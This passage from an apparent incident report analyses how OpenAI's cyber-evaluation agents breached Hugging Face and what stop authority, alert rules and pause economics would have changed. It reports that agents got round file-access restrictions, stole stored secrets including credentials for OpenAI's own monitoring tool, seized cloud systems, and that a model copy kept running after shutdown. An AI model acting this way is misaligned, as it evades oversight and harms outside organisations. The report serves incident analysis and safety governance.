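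OpenAI also plans to clarify *decision rights*, meaning who may pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. Making someone explicitly responsible for restarts could be the most useful change. OpenAI had already interrupted its cyber evaluations in early July, and the breach happened because it resumed them before anyone in charge understood the agents' behaviour. If restarting had required approval from both security and alignment staff, the alignment staff would at least have heard what the security staff had found.

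When monitors detect worrying behaviour, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page them at any hour. If responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

The new rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, they asked whether they needed to stop the evaluation, and it continued in the absence of a strong reason to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false before continuing. The alert was true, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

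On 19 July, the alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool, and took control of part of its cloud systems. The theft of the secrets began at 14:43. Under the new rule, which allows 30 minutes for notification and another 30 for responders to act, responders would have paused the evaluation by about 13:03, 100 minutes before the theft began. The rule covers alerts from chain-of-thought monitors, and this one came from a different tool, so the comparison is only rough.

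A rule about stopping is also useless if the company can't carry it out. OpenAI did not finish shutting down the research model's family until 23 July, and six days later it found another copy still running. In August it was still developing software to stop evaluations across the company. It was also still "developing" the triggers and would identify the responsible teams "with more specificity".

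*Authority to stop* is the recognised right to pause or end a deployment without first getting agreement from the people who want it. Technical ability is not enough, because an on-call engineer who can shut down a test may expect to spend the next week defending the decision to the people whose release she delayed. If a rule requires her to pause, she doesn't have to defend the decision, and the person who wants to continue has to supply the evidence. For the same reason, OpenAI's word "expected" is stronger than giving responders the option to stop, though weaker than an obligation that someone later checks.

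Formal authority may not be enough either if staff fear for their jobs. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three wrote a joint letter describing current employees as "afraid to speak". OpenAI says the three repeatedly broke its rules on sensitive information. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

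The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and none of the three claims to have lost a job for stopping a test. But what an engineer thinks happened to them may influence her decision about whether to pause one. OpenAI could reduce the fear of being punished by publishing, at least internally, examples of people who paused a run, turned out to be wrong and faced no consequences.

### When a pause is worth its cost

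A simple calculation supports pausing on weak evidence. Let p be the chance that continuing will cause a serious loss, L the loss that a pause would avoid, and C the cost of the pause. Continuing has an expected loss of p × L, so pausing is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

In an invented example, pausing a test costs $50,000 and would avoid a loss of $5 million. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent, which is $50,000 divided by $5 million. An engineer who thinks the chance is 2 per cent should pause the test, even though she is 98 per cent sure that nothing will happen.

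Most such pauses will look like mistakes. If staff pause 100 tests that each carry a 2 per cent risk, they spend $5 million and avoid an expected $10 million in losses, but about 98 of the tests would have been fine. A manager who judges each pause by its outcome will conclude that the engineers are far too nervous. If the risk were only 0.1 per cent, the same pauses would cost $5 million to avoid an expected $500,000 in losses, and the manager would be right. Severity triggers are meant to separate these two kinds of alert so that staff don't have to guess the probability.

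L is the loss that the pause would avoid, which may be much smaller than the loss people fear. If staff stop a test, repair the obvious fault and restart without finding the underlying cause, they may avoid very little. OpenAI's interruption in early July seems to have been a pause of this kind. If a pause has a one in five chance of revealing the cause, the expected loss avoided falls from $5 million to $1 million, and the threshold for pausing rises to 5 per cent. Better investigation increases the expected loss that a pause avoids, so it justifies pausing on weaker evidence.

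Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on whose losses count. If the company running the test would bear only a quarter of the $5 million loss, it will count only $1.25 million and pause only if the risk is above 4 per cent. At a risk of 2 per cent it would continue, even though stopping would be better for the company and its victims combined. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI's evaluation continued on 27 June. However, OpenAI also bore large costs. It paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Stopping one evaluation in June would probably have cost much less.

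The formula also shows why splitting information between teams is dangerous. Suppose an evaluation normally has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a serious breach, and three independent warning signs are each five times as likely to appear in evaluations that lead to a breach as in those that don't.

| Warning signs a person knows about | Chance of a breach | Decision with a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
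| None | 0.1% | Continue |
| One | 0.5% | Continue |
| Two | 2.4% | Pause |
| Three | 11% | Pause |

If three teams each see one sign, each is right to continue, but the company has enough information between them to justify a pause. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. The real signs were not independent, since the message board figured in both the May observation and the June alert, so together they were less informative than those in the example. But the hindsight and ownership explanations can still both be true. Each sign may have been weak on its own, and nobody with the power to stop the work may have seen them together.

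### What this means for ordinary companies

This case does not show that a retailer's support agent is likely to break into another company. OpenAI was testing hacking ability with safeguards switched off, on tasks that were sometimes impossible, and it let the agents work for far longer than its commercial products allow. The model that led the attack was not for sale. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity.

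OpenAI also reports that its agents' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI sells the product and ran these experiments itself, using the same test that had caused the trouble. A much lower rate for commercial agents is still plausible, but it would not be zero, and a popular product may do many more tasks than a laboratory runs in a test.

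The earlier behaviour arose in tasks closer to ordinary work. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the files it linked to, so it tried to get around the restriction. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left the note that began the message board. Neither task was about hacking. Business agents meet broken links and missing files every day, and a supplier's safeguards should make them stop and ask. Other developers have had this problem too. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

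The retailer could repeat the organisational failures more easily than the technical ones. It could easily have a support worker who notices an odd reply in May, an IT contractor who dismisses an alert in June, and a manager who repairs a fault in July without hearing about either. The retailer could do better without a 24-hour response team if one person kept a list of every strange thing the agent did and anyone restarting the agent after a fault had to read the list first.

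Pausing an agent is harder for the retailer than for OpenAI, which could stop an internal test without any customer noticing, because the retailer's customers would have to wait for a person to answer. That delay may still do little harm compared with a leak, as in the earlier example of a three-day pause. A firm with nobody on duty at night could have software pause the agent after a severe alert and leave the tickets for staff to answer in the morning.

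The retailer also depends on warnings from outside. OpenAI learned of the breach at Hugging Face from a public announcement, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI told it four days later. A firm that buys an agent may likewise find out late that the supplier has seen the same agent misbehave elsewhere. The retailer's contract could require the supplier to report such behaviour promptly to a named person, who would need the authority to switch the agent off before the two companies had agreed on the cause.
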